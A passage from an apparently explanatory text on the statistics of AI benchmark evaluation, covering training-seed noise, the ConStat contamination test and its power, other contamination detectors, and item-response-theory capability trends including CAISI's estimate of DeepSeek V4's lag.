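- Seed noise, in their narrower sense, is the standard deviation across models that differ only in their starting weights. They first average each model's score over its last few checkpoints, to smooth out fluctuation within the run.
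- Data-order noise is the same calculation for models that differ only in the order of the training data.
- Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of the scores of the last few checkpoints in a single run.

Checkpoint noise can be substantial, and it takes almost no extra work to measure because developers already save checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. The published score therefore depended partly on exactly when training stopped.

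Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks with high checkpoint noise also tended to have high seed noise and data-order noise. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in seed noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. They concluded that checkpoint noise is a reasonable estimate of training noise in general.

The correlation is good evidence for using checkpoint noise to identify noisy benchmarks, but it does not show that checkpoint noise and seed noise are equal. It would be just as high if seed noise were about twice checkpoint noise on every benchmark, or about half. An evaluator who wants a standard deviation in points therefore still needs some retrained models to establish the ratio. Checkpoint noise is also likely to miss some of the variation between seeds, because the last checkpoints of a run share the same starting weights and nearly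 all of their training history. Anything the seed determined early in training will be common to all of them, so the unusually biased copy of BERT might well have looked stable from one late checkpoint to the next. The study's benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the correlation is untested for behaviours such as sycophancy.

Heineman and colleagues also used checkpoint noise to rate benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio:

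Signal-to-noise ratio = (largest gap between two models ÷ average score) / (standard deviation of last checkpoints ÷ average score)

The signal-to-noise ratio takes its signal from a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing, and its noise from the last checkpoints of a single run. One test used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide to which benchmarks gave correct predictions, but the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in prediction accuracy between benchmarks.

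Detecting a difference between two single checkpoints with 80% power requires a gap of about four noise standard deviations, by the same arithmetic as in the table above. If a benchmark's ratio is below four, one score per model is not enough to reliably separate even the best and worst models in the group. For models of about 32 billion parameters, the ratio is 4.7 for ARC-Challenge, 2.7 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 2.0 for SocialIQA (reasoning about social situations). Ratios from different groups are not strictly comparable, however, because the largest gap tends to grow with the number of models in the group.

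Benchmarks with more questions were not always less noisy. An automatically generated benchmark of some 33,000 questions had the highest checkpoint noise of those the team subsampled, higher than a 300-question subset of the ARC-Easy benchmark. Averaging several late checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% when the team scored models by their average across all 30 benchmarks. But this smooths only the fluctuation within each run and does not remove the differences between seeds.

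### Seeds in fine-tuning

Most experiments on model behaviour fine-tune a finished model, which takes little enough compute to repeat. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open-weight models to reason in Greek, and spent weeks comparing training datasets and recipes before checking how much the seed alone affected results. They then trained one configuration of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Every data and recipe effect they had measured from single runs was smaller than the 7.7-point range, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

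The usual error bar, ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions, did not reflect this variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large, but they don't specify which figures they are comparing. The range between the best and worst runs is 2.3 times the error bar. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times the corresponding standard error.

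Some behaviours were stable across the three runs, while others varied widely. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. Part of the drop in accuracy came from the logic questions, where the share of true statements that the model labelled correctly fell from 85% to 17% with the change of seed, because it answered "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos treat the length of the reasoning as better evidence of stability than the share of Greek reasoning, which was already at its maximum, where scores have little room to vary.

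The BERT copies had steady accuracy but widely varying bias, whereas here accuracy varied and some behaviours were steady. Seed noise on one measure is therefore a poor guide to seed noise on another, even for the same models.

To find out how many runs they would have needed, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the standard formula

n ≥ 2 × ( (1.96 + z) × σ / Δ )²

where n is the number of models per recipe, σ is the seed standard deviation, Δ is the true difference between the recipes, and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. With σ at 4.4 points, their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take 11 models per recipe at 90% power, or 8 at 80%. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, or 30. They could not afford either. One accuracy effect did hold up, a 6.9-point difference that they trace to the half of the training data without written-out reasoning, and it rested on 15 separately trained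 models.

Even these requirements are guesses, because three runs give a very imprecise estimate of σ. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of models needed to detect a 6.3-point effect at 80% power could be from three to about 300. Two of the runs scored near 76% and the third scored well below that, which may mean that this recipe usually works and occasionally fails. If so, a bell curve describes the noise badly, and three runs are too few to estimate how often the recipe fails. Two seeds can reveal that a result depends on the seed, but they estimate the standard deviation even less precisely, with a 95% interval from about half the estimate to 32 times it.

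### Claims about weights and claims about a recipe

An error bar computed from the questions alone estimates how one trained model would score on further questions of the same kind, not how another model from the same recipe would score. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the trained model, which they call the artifact, from the procedure that produced it.

For many purposes, seed noise can be ignored because only the behaviour of one particular set of weights matters. A company deciding whether to replace the model in its product wants to know how the new model behaves, since its users will interact only with that set of weights. If the new model is more sycophantic than the old one, users are affected in the same way whether the cause was the training method or an unlucky seed. The same applies to a regulator who asks whether a deployed model exceeds a limit. Both the company and the regulator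 still need to account for question noise, response noise and judge error.

The situation changes when an evaluator wants to say why the models differ. Suppose a developer tries a new training method, and the resulting model is sycophantic in 20% of conversations while one trained by the old method is at 12%. With 1,880 conversations per model, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so the two models almost certainly differ. But if retraining by either method would move the rate by a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error for the comparison between methods is

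√( 1.2² + 3² + 3² ) = 4.4 points

and the eight-point gap is only 1.8 standard errors. The same data therefore show convincingly that the models differ and leave open whether the method is responsible. No number of extra conversations would settle it, since unlimited conversations would only bring the standard error down to 4.2.

Training five models by each method, and testing each model on its own 1,880 conversations, lowers the standard error to about 2 points and the minimum detectable shift to about 6. If the developer can train only one model by the new method, it can train several by the old method and apply Crawford and Howell's test for a single case. If five old-method models have a standard deviation of 3 points, the new model's result must differ from their average by more than 9.1 points to count as evidence that the method changed something. Even then, a single model gives only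 a rough estimate of the method's average effect.

This matters for safety in research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The claim that the training causes the bad behaviour is about the training recipe, and resampling the questions put to one fine-tuned model cannot show how a second fine-tuning run would have turned out. Experimenters have to fine-tune again with other seeds and include the variation between runs in the error bar. Even then, the result applies only to the base model shared by all the runs, since a base model pretrained with another seed might respond differently.

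Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for uncertainty about both the seeds and the test questions. Given 25 models and a set of questions, it draws 25 models at random, allowing repeats, and draws a new set of questions in the same way. It then averages the drawn models' scores on those questions and repeats the process, 1,000 times in their experiments. The spread of the averages reflects the combined uncertainty.

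They used it to test a remedy for gender bias, training on extra sentences with the gendered pronouns swapped. When they gave each of the 25 copies some of this further training, the average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). They could compare each treated copy with its own untreated version, so the large differences between seeds mostly cancelled. They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered data. These had no untreated counterparts and averaged 0.19, apparently a further improvement on 0.26, but the p-value for that difference was 0.13. Resampling only the questions would have given 0.053, and resampling only the seeds 0.005, so leaving out either source of variation would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

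Comparing one model per recipe would have been far too insensitive here. The seed standard deviation is about 0.1, so the minimum detectable shift would be about 0.4, nearly the whole of the original bias.

Evaluators can also make a claim about a recipe without noticing. If a developer tests a model, then retrains it with the same recipe before release, the earlier results apply to the new model only to within seed noise. With the BERT copies, a developer could have approved a model with a bias correlation of 0.37 and released one with 0.57.

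### Frontier models

Developers almost never retrain a frontier model just to measure how much the results vary, so nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows its seed noise. Heineman and colleagues say that measuring seed noise at large scale takes too much compute. Their twenty 1-billion-parameter models alone took about 23,000 hours of processor time.

Extrapolating from small models is risky, because noise does not fall steadily with size. Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise in the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models as a percentage of the average score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 15% in the smallest model to 2.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. On MMLU it was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6% and 1.2%, in order of increasing model size. These figures are also for pretrained models, which have not had the further training that shapes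 how a commercial assistant talks to people.

An evaluator comparing two frontier models can show that the released weights behave differently, and say how confident they are in that finding, but usually cannot tell whether a change in training method caused the difference. The developer could do somewhat better by repeating the later, cheaper stages of training with new seeds. This would measure how much noise those stages add, but not how much pretraining adds.

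## A contamination test that relies on twenty reference models

A model can score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions. This problem is called contamination. Retraining the model without those questions would show how much they raised its score, but outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model and developers rarely do. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead uses twenty other models to check whether the target model's benchmark score is higher than its score on a comparable test would predict.

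They define a score as contaminated to the extent that it does not carry over to the comparable test. A model that gained a general skill from training on the benchmark's questions would therefore pass. A model that was never trained on them might still fail if its developer released it because it scored best on them out of a hundred trial versions.

The comparison test can consist of reworded questions, which detect a model that has memorised the exact wording. New questions of the same kind also detect a model that recognises the old problems when they are reworded. A different public benchmark for the same skill detects a model whose ability is specific to one benchmark, which Dekoninck and colleagues regard as the mildest form of contamination. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to reword the questions and write about 1,000 new ones for each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, MMLU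 and HellaSwag (a test of common sense).

### From a comparison score to an expected score

The two tests may differ in difficulty, so a simple subtraction would mislead. The reference models show how scores on one test translate into scores on the other:

1. Score every reference on both tests, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each test separately and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. The two scores in a pair need not come from the same model.
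3. Fit a smooth curve H through the pairs.
4. Read off the curve at the target's comparison score. This gives its expected benchmark score.
5. Subtract the expected score from the actual one. The remainder is the excess.

The curve is a smoothing spline, which minimises

Σ (y_k − H(x_k))² + λ ∫ H″(x)² dx

where x_k and y_k are the kth lowest scores on the comparison test and the benchmark. The second term penalises bends in the curve, and cross-validation sets the penalty λ by checking how well the curve predicts points left out of the fit.

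In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, which corresponds to 37% on the benchmark. Its actual benchmark score is 72%, an excess of 35 points with a p-value of 0.01%.

Sorting corrects for noise in the reference scores. A high comparison score is usually inflated a little by luck, so a curve fitted to each model's own pair of scores comes out too flat. The curve then predicts too low a benchmark score for a strong target, so the target looks contaminated. When Dekoninck and colleagues simulated noisy references, only the version without sorting raised too many false alarms.

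### Resampling the questions and the references

Another panel of twenty models would have given a slightly different curve. To allow for this, ConStat resamples both the questions and the reference models, much as the Multi-Bootstrap resamples questions and retrained copies. For each draw, ConStat refits the curve and recalculates the excess. On average, a draw contains about 13 of the twenty models.

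ConStat turns the results into what statisticians call a pivotal interval:

lower bound = 2 × (original estimate) − (95th percentile of the bootstrap estimates)

If bootstrap estimates reach four points above the original estimate, the original may be four points above the true value. For Mistral-7b-v0.1, the estimated excess on GSM8K was 8.25 points and the lower bound was 4.48, which implies that the 95th percentile of the bootstrap estimates was about 12. The p-value is the share of bootstrap estimates that exceed twice the original estimate, which was 0.15% for this model.

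Dekoninck and colleagues checked the p-values on simulated models, with 1,000 simulations per scenario. The target was never contaminated, so 5% of p-values should have fallen below 0.05, 10% below 0.10, and so on. In a scenario with noisy, widely varying reference models and a curved relationship between the tests, resampling only the questions made the p-values cluster near 0 and 1. The curve fitted to the reference models was a little too high or too low, and resampling questions could not reveal that error. An evaluator using this version would have confidently flagged many clean models as contaminated.

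Converting both scores into standard deviations from the panel's average, as in the comparison of changes between two rounds, also produced too many false alarms when the relationship was curved.

Another scenario used only five references, which lay close together. The spline fitted local irregularities in them and gave unreliable p-values until a random-guessing model was added. But the results were the same with and without resampling the references, so the scenario is weak evidence that five models are enough to resample. For a simple average, the bootstrap understates the standard error by 2.5% with twenty models and by 11% with five.

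### Detection in deliberately contaminated models

For a test on real models, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Instruct-7b and Microsoft's Phi-2 on benchmark questions. They trained 70 versions with different settings and discarded nine whose training ended in a sudden spike in error. That left 61 versions, 46 trained on the actual questions and 15 on reworded ones. They trained on only half of each benchmark, so the gap in scores between the two halves showed the true inflation.

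With reworded questions as the comparison test, ConStat detected 41 of the 46 models (89%) and the best rival method detected 39 (85%), a difference too small to show that ConStat is better. With new questions, ConStat detected 60 of all 61 models (98%) and the best rival detected 43 (71%). The best rivals also had help that a real auditor would lack, because Dekoninck and colleagues tuned those methods' thresholds on questions known to be clean. The only rival that needed no such tuning detected 22% of the models with reworded questions and 16% with new ones.

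These rates depend on how heavily the models were contaminated. On GSM8K, 14 of the 18 fine-tuned models had a true inflation above 10 points, with a maximum of 79. ConStat detected one of the two models with the least inflation (6.3 and 6.5 points) and missed the other.

ConStat's estimates correlated closely with the true inflation across all the models (r² = 0.94), but a high correlation does not rule out a constant error. On GSM8K, the estimates were too high for 17 of the 18 models and averaged 3.6 points too high across all 18. Perhaps training on half of the real questions also helped somewhat with the other half, which would make the true inflation look smaller. An error of this size matters for a model inflated by eight points but hardly matters for one inflated by 60.

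Dekoninck and colleagues do not report the power of the test, but we can calculate it from their lower bounds. In a one-sided test at 5%, the bound lies about 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. For Mistral-7b-v0.1 on GSM8K, the gap of 3.77 points between the estimate and the bound therefore implies a standard error of 2.3 points. For 80% power, the test needs a shift of 1.645 + 0.84, or 2.49, standard errors, which is 5.7 points. The table gives the same calculation for each Mistral-7b-v0.1 result.

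| Benchmark | Minimum detectable shift, reworded questions | Minimum detectable shift, new questions | Minimum detectable shift, different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2.4 points | 2.8 points | 2.7 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.5 points | 3.9 points | 6.5 points |
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 4.4 points | not tested |
| GSM8K | 5.4 points | 5.7 points | 15.6 points |

For their survey of popular models, Dekoninck and colleagues mostly used a stricter 1% threshold, which raises the figure for GSM8K with new questions to 7.3 points.

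ConStat gives no upper bound, so a negative result doesn't limit how large the inflation could be. It estimated that Llama-3-Instruct-70b's GSM8K score was inflated by 3.05 points, with a lower bound of −1.03, which was not significant (p = 9%). If the error is symmetrical, the true inflation could be as high as about 7 points.

### Clean models that do not lie on the curve

A clean model may be better at one test than at the other because of how its developer trained it, and the bootstrap does not account for this variation. Resampling the references shows how far the curve might move, but not how far a single clean model typically lies from it. Sorting hides this distance further because it separates each model's two scores. The single-case t-test allows for such variation with the 1 under its square root, but ConStat has no equivalent. The simulations could not reveal this problem because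 the simulated target always had exactly the same ability on both tests, even when the references did not.

By ConStat's definition this is not an error, because any excess above a chosen limit counts as contamination, and Dekoninck and colleagues set the limit at zero. But with unlimited questions, that limit would flag about half of all clean models as contaminated.

Their results suggest that such deviations can be large. On new ARC questions, Llama-3-70b had an excess of 6.6 points, and they concluded that it was contaminated. Phi-3-mini had an excess of −6.9 points, and its own contamination cannot explain a negative figure. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text written by other AI models, which may have made GPT-4 Turbo's questions easier for them. Or contamination in other reference models may have raised the curve.

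The standard error for Mistral-7b-v0.1 on ARC is about 1.6 points. If clean models were also scattered around the curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a nominal 5% test would flag about 19% of them. To correct for this, an evaluator could leave each reference model out of the panel in turn, calculate its excess, and compare the target's excess with the spread of those figures.

A fault in the test setup can also push a model off the curve. Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-4b scored 6.5% on GSM8K, and ConStat flagged it with an excess of 5.4 points and a p-value below 0.01%. But the smaller 1.8b version scored 31% and the 7b version 55%, so the 4b model probably failed to answer in the expected format. Its expected score was about 1%, and at that level a few correct answers look like contamination.

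### Contaminated references

Dekoninck and colleagues cannot guarantee that their reference models are clean, but they argue that a contaminated reference only makes the test more conservative. Its inflated benchmark score raises the curve, so the target's expected score rises and its excess over that score shrinks. Sorting the scores supports this argument, because raising one score cannot lower any entry in the sorted list.

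This protects clean models but reduces the test's power. Suppose contamination has added eight points to a target's GSM8K score. With a clean panel and new questions, ConStat would detect this about 97% of the time. If contaminated references have raised the curve by four points, the apparent excess is four points and the power drops to 54%. If the same leaked questions had helped every model equally, no excess would remain.

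The test is not always conservative, however. If the reference models were trained on MathQA, the public benchmark that ConStat compares with GSM8K, ConStat will predict too low a GSM8K score from a given MathQA score, and a clean target's GSM8K score will look inflated. Newly written comparison questions avoid this problem as long as nobody has trained on them.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked the reference models for contamination by testing each one against the others, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the false-discovery rate at 5%. With reworded questions they flagged none. With new questions they flagged Llama-3-70b on ARC, Llama-2-Instruct-70b on HellaSwag, and Mistral-7b-v0.1 on both HellaSwag and GSM8K, with excesses of 3 to 8 points. Meta had itself reported Llama-2's contamination on HellaSwag, which supports one of the four findings. Dekoninck and colleagues removed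 Mistral-7b-v0.1 but kept the two Llama models to avoid raising the false-alarm rate.

This check finds references that are more contaminated than the rest, but not contamination that the references share. Removing a model with a high excess while keeping Phi-3-mini, which has a large negative excess, also lowers the curve and makes the test a little more likely to flag later targets.

### Other families and newer models

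After the removal, nine of the twenty references were Llama models, four came from Mistral, and seven came from four other developers. The panel still included Mistral-Instruct-7b-v0.1, which Mistral had built from the model that Dekoninck and colleagues removed. The bootstrap draws these models as if they were independent. Resampling developers instead of individual models would be more cautious, but there are only six developers.

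The evidence can also look stronger than it is when the tested models are related. ConStat flagged the top three 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, with excesses of 7.2 to 7.6 points on GSM8K. Their GSM8K scores were 74.5%, 74.5% and 74.7%, and their results on the other benchmarks were almost as close. Dekoninck and colleagues note that leaderboard entrants often merge existing models, so the three detections may count as only one.

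ConStat does not require the references to resemble the target in ability or architecture. Dissimilar references can work when both tests require the same kind of answer, but they failed when the formats differed. A model can write out its working on GSM8K but must choose an answer immediately on MathQA. Phi-2 scored 59% on GSM8K, 36 points more than its MathQA score predicted, but the excess was −0.3 when the prediction came from new GSM8K-style questions. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Phi-2's training in step-by-step reasoning explains the 36-point gap. StableLM-2-Zephyr-3b, another small model, scored 52% on GSM8K, although its MathQA score predicted 3%.

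A panel from 2024 is a poor match for current models because its best GSM8K score was 90%. Under the formal definition, the expected score of a target that beats every reference on the comparison test is the panel's best benchmark score, so a model that was simply better than the whole panel would count as contaminated. The spline avoids this by extending the curve past the last reference, but there are no data there to check the curve's shape. Even if that shape is right, a target with an expected score of 95% can exceed it by at most five points, which is less than the minimum detectable shift on GSM8K.

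Newer reference models would cover the right range of ability, but more of them are likely to be contaminated because the benchmark's questions had been online for longer when they were trained. The 2024 panel also contains no models that reason at length before answering, so a target model that does may depart from the panel's curve for the same reason as Phi-2. An evaluator could instead fit a trend through successive releases, but that requires assumptions about how fast models improve.

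### How much exposure a test can detect

Other methods look for traces of the questions in the model's behaviour, such as unusually high probabilities for text it has seen. They need reference texts instead of reference models, and the reference texts cause similar problems. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods, though not ConStat, on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

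One part of the study used 2,000 documents from each of several sources, half of which had been in the models' training data. LLM Dataset Inference, which compares the suspect text with similar text that the model has not seen, was right in 28 of 32 cases. However, when the unseen text differed in style, the method could treat the difference as evidence of training. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates its own comparison text, was right in 12 of the 32 cases, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. CoDeC, which checks whether showing the model other examples from the same dataset lowers its confidence, flagged all 32 cases and was right in 16.

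Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate in advance how much exposure such a method could find. They define a detector's efficacy, e, as the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation on unseen ones. If the model has seen a fraction α of m questions, the detector's average moves by αe standard deviations, and its standard error is 1/√m. The smallest fraction that a one-sided 5% test detects with 80% power is therefore

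α_min ≈ 2.49 / ( e√m )

In one experiment, they trained a model of 160 million parameters on four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading test. The best detector's efficacy was 0.74 for exact copies and 0.34 for copies with shuffled words. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable fractions of contaminated questions would be about 11% and 23%, respectively. Training on the answers alone also seemed to leave a weak trace. But when Shihab and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds and trained a matching clean model for each, the clean models showed the same signal.

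A better detector can only help so much. Shihab and colleagues show that

power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½√( (1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1 )

where ρ is the highest efficacy that any detector could achieve with the same kind of evidence. If ρ is 0.5 and the model has seen 5% of 1,000 questions, no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can have more than 52% power. Averaging the best possible score over the questions would give only about 20%.

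The formula for α_min was unreliable for planning small tests. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose the number of questions for 80% power in nine experiments that met their validity checks. It gave 14 to 72 questions, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. Simulating the test on calibration data worked better, reaching the target in six of eight experiments, with two too close to call. In the ninth, the simulation correctly produced no recommendation. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down in small samples, but they did not isolate the cause. The minimum detectable shifts calculated above for ConStat use the same approximation, though with far more questions.

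They also devised a lower limit for the exposed fraction that does not assume a bell curve. With 512 questions it never rose above zero, even for contaminated sets. Certifying that a model had seen 10 to 20% of a benchmark would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 questions in each group, so an auditor cannot conclude anything from a limit of zero on an ordinary benchmark. Their models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. The method also requires questions that the auditor knows the model has or has not seen, and outsiders rarely have these for a commercial model.

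Seeing a question in advance raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. If a model would get 80% on GSM8K unaided, seeing a tenth of the questions can add at most two points. To gain the 5.7 points that ConStat needs with new questions, it would have to memorise the answers to nearly 29% of the benchmark. A model that would get 37% unaided would need to memorise only 9%.

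## New releases compared with earlier ones

Developers and evaluators most often compare a new model with its predecessors. Unlike the panels discussed so far, these models form a sequence in which each generation has usually been more capable than the last, so a new model is expected to beat their average. To judge whether it is unusually capable, an evaluator has to fit a trend through the earlier releases and compare the new model with that trend.

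Few benchmarks last long enough to measure the trend across both old and new models, because old models score near zero on today's hardest tests and today's models get nearly full marks on the old ones.

### One scale for models and tests

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and university exams, gets round this problem. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each AI model has a capability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

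P = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(θ − δ) )

A model answers a question correctly half the time when its capability equals the question's difficulty. Each further unit of capability, called a logit, multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both tests.

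Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks. They predict a model's score from the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope that lets scores rise faster with capability on some benchmarks than on others. They use 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven per model. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, OpenAI's later o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of frontier models, those that set a new record when they came out, rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

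This scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Every other value depends on the whole dataset, so new results for some models can shift the scores of models that nobody has retested.

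The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different numerical scale. Epoch gave o1 a score of 142.3 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.7 in a later table. Epoch estimates that the frontier advances by 15 points a year, so the difference equals about ten days of progress. That hardly matters for a comparison across several years, but it could matter for two models released a month apart. If the whole scale moved by 0.4 points, the change causes errors only when an evaluator compares scores from different editions of the index. If o1 moved relative to the other models, comparisons within one edition also depend on when Epoch fitted the index.

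The error bars that Ho and colleagues draw around each model's estimated capability show how far the estimate would have to move before the total error of the fit rose by 5%. They indicate how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but they are not standard errors, so they don't help in calculating what the index can detect.

A single capability score also omits differences in what each developer's models are good at. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding more programming tests would therefore tend to raise a new Claude model's capability score. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would also change the scores slightly, because the fit would give that benchmark double weight.

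### Looking for an acceleration

Some researchers expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the research. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale would reveal such a change. They fit two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the capabilities of frontier models and estimate the date of the breakpoint. They count the change as an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

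The procedure was tested on simulated histories in which the models' true capabilities were known. Benchmarks got steadily harder, while models improved at a constant rate and then suddenly two, four or eight times as fast. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the procedure detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. The size of the acceleration had little effect on the delay, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

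Ho and colleagues then ran null tests on histories with no acceleration. The procedure falsely detected acceleration in 38% of them on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They therefore recommend using the procedure only as a prompt for further investigation.

Even if the procedure caught every real acceleration, its false-alarm rate of 38% means that an alarm could multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6. This would raise an initial estimate of 10% to no more than 23%. The detection time of two to three months also looks less impressive because the false-alarm rate is nearly eight times the usual 5%, and any detector can react faster if it is allowed more false alarms.

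The change is hard to detect largely because it is small. Three months at twice the usual pace adds only 0.14 units to the frontier, which is the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and the ten strongest models in the dataset lie within about 0.2 units of one another. A procedure sensitive enough to detect such a small change will also pick up ordinary scatter between releases. Letting the procedure choose the breakpoint makes false alarms more likely, because a search over many dates is likely to find one where the slopes differ by chance. Rechecking after every release raises the risk further. Ho and colleagues suggest using methods from sequential testing, which limit the false-alarm rate over repeated checks.

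On the real data, the best breakpoint fell in April 2024. The frontier gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. This small shortfall is not evidence against a doubling, because if the estimates scatter evenly around the truth, a real doubling would produce an estimate below 2 about half the time.

Ho and colleagues cite as support a study of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The doubling time for that length fell from seven months to four in 2024, making growth 1.75 times as fast. Because the two measures use different tasks, the speed-up is less likely to be an artefact of particular benchmarks. But they cover many of the same models, so a run of unusually strong releases in 2024 would have raised both.

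### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses a trend line to express a gap in capability as a length of time. In its evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and CAISI weighted these five domains equally. On its scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 ± 28, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 (95% confidence intervals).

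CAISI used least squares to fit one straight line to American frontier models and another to Chinese ones, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek V4 was similar in capability to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI gives no uncertainty interval for the lag itself.

The lag is the horizontal distance on the chart from the new model to the American line. If the line rises by b points a month, then roughly

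SE of lag = √( SE_target² + SE_line² ) / b

where SE_target is the measurement error of the new model's score and SE_line is the uncertainty in the height of the line at the date when it reaches that score. If GPT-5.5 lies close to the American line, the 460 points between it and DeepSeek V4 took eight months, or about 57 points a month. It may lie somewhat above the line, so 50 is a reasonable round figure. The margin of 28 points on DeepSeek V4's score is then worth little more than two weeks.

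Scatter among the American models adds more uncertainty. Suppose ten of them came out two months apart and deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 60 points, a little over a month's progress. The uncertainty in the line at the relevant date is then about 19 points, and the measurement error on DeepSeek V4 is about 14. The combined uncertainty is 24 points, or half a month. The 95% interval for the lag therefore runs from about seven months to nine.

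That interval describes the distance to the average trend. A comparison with one American model, GPT-5, also has to include that model's own deviation of 60 points. The interval is then about three months either way, because GPT-5 could easily have arrived ahead of the trend or behind it.

The same calculation can compare two models directly, without a trend line. CAISI treats DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini (749 ± 46) as similar in capability. If their errors are independent, the 51-point difference between them has a standard error of 27 points and is just short of statistical significance. The minimum detectable shift is 77 points, or about a month and a half of progress.

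CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which followed in July, explains the trend line in more detail. CAISI counts a model as frontier if its estimated capability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country, and starts the line at o1, the first frontier model to support reasoning. CAISI shades a Working–Hotelling band around the line and rejects, at the 95% confidence level, any straight line that leaves the band at any point.

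This band covers only the uncertainty in the trend and leaves out the scatter of individual models around it, so it can mislead a reader who wants to know whether a new release is unusual. In the example with ten models, the band extends 122 points either side of the line two months after the last release, while the 95% prediction interval for a model released then extends 168 points. A model could therefore fall well outside the band without being unusual. The minimum detectable shift for one new release is about 230 points, or nearly five months of progress.

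Counting only record-setting models also places the line above the typical release from leading developers, because models with scores that are too high by luck are more likely to qualify and releases that don't set a record are excluded. For the same reason, the scatter around the line understates how much these developers' releases vary.

The choice of tests can matter more than all of this. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, whereas CAISI's suite gave a lag of eight months. Even within CAISI's suite, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in the main table, one in science and three in mathematics. It trailed badly in cybersecurity, on a private software test and in abstract reasoning, where it scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%. Weighting the five domains differently would therefore change the lag. CAISI committed to its suite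 in advance, so it did not pick benchmarks to suit a conclusion, but other suites would also have been reasonable. The margin of 28 points is far too small to account for that choice.

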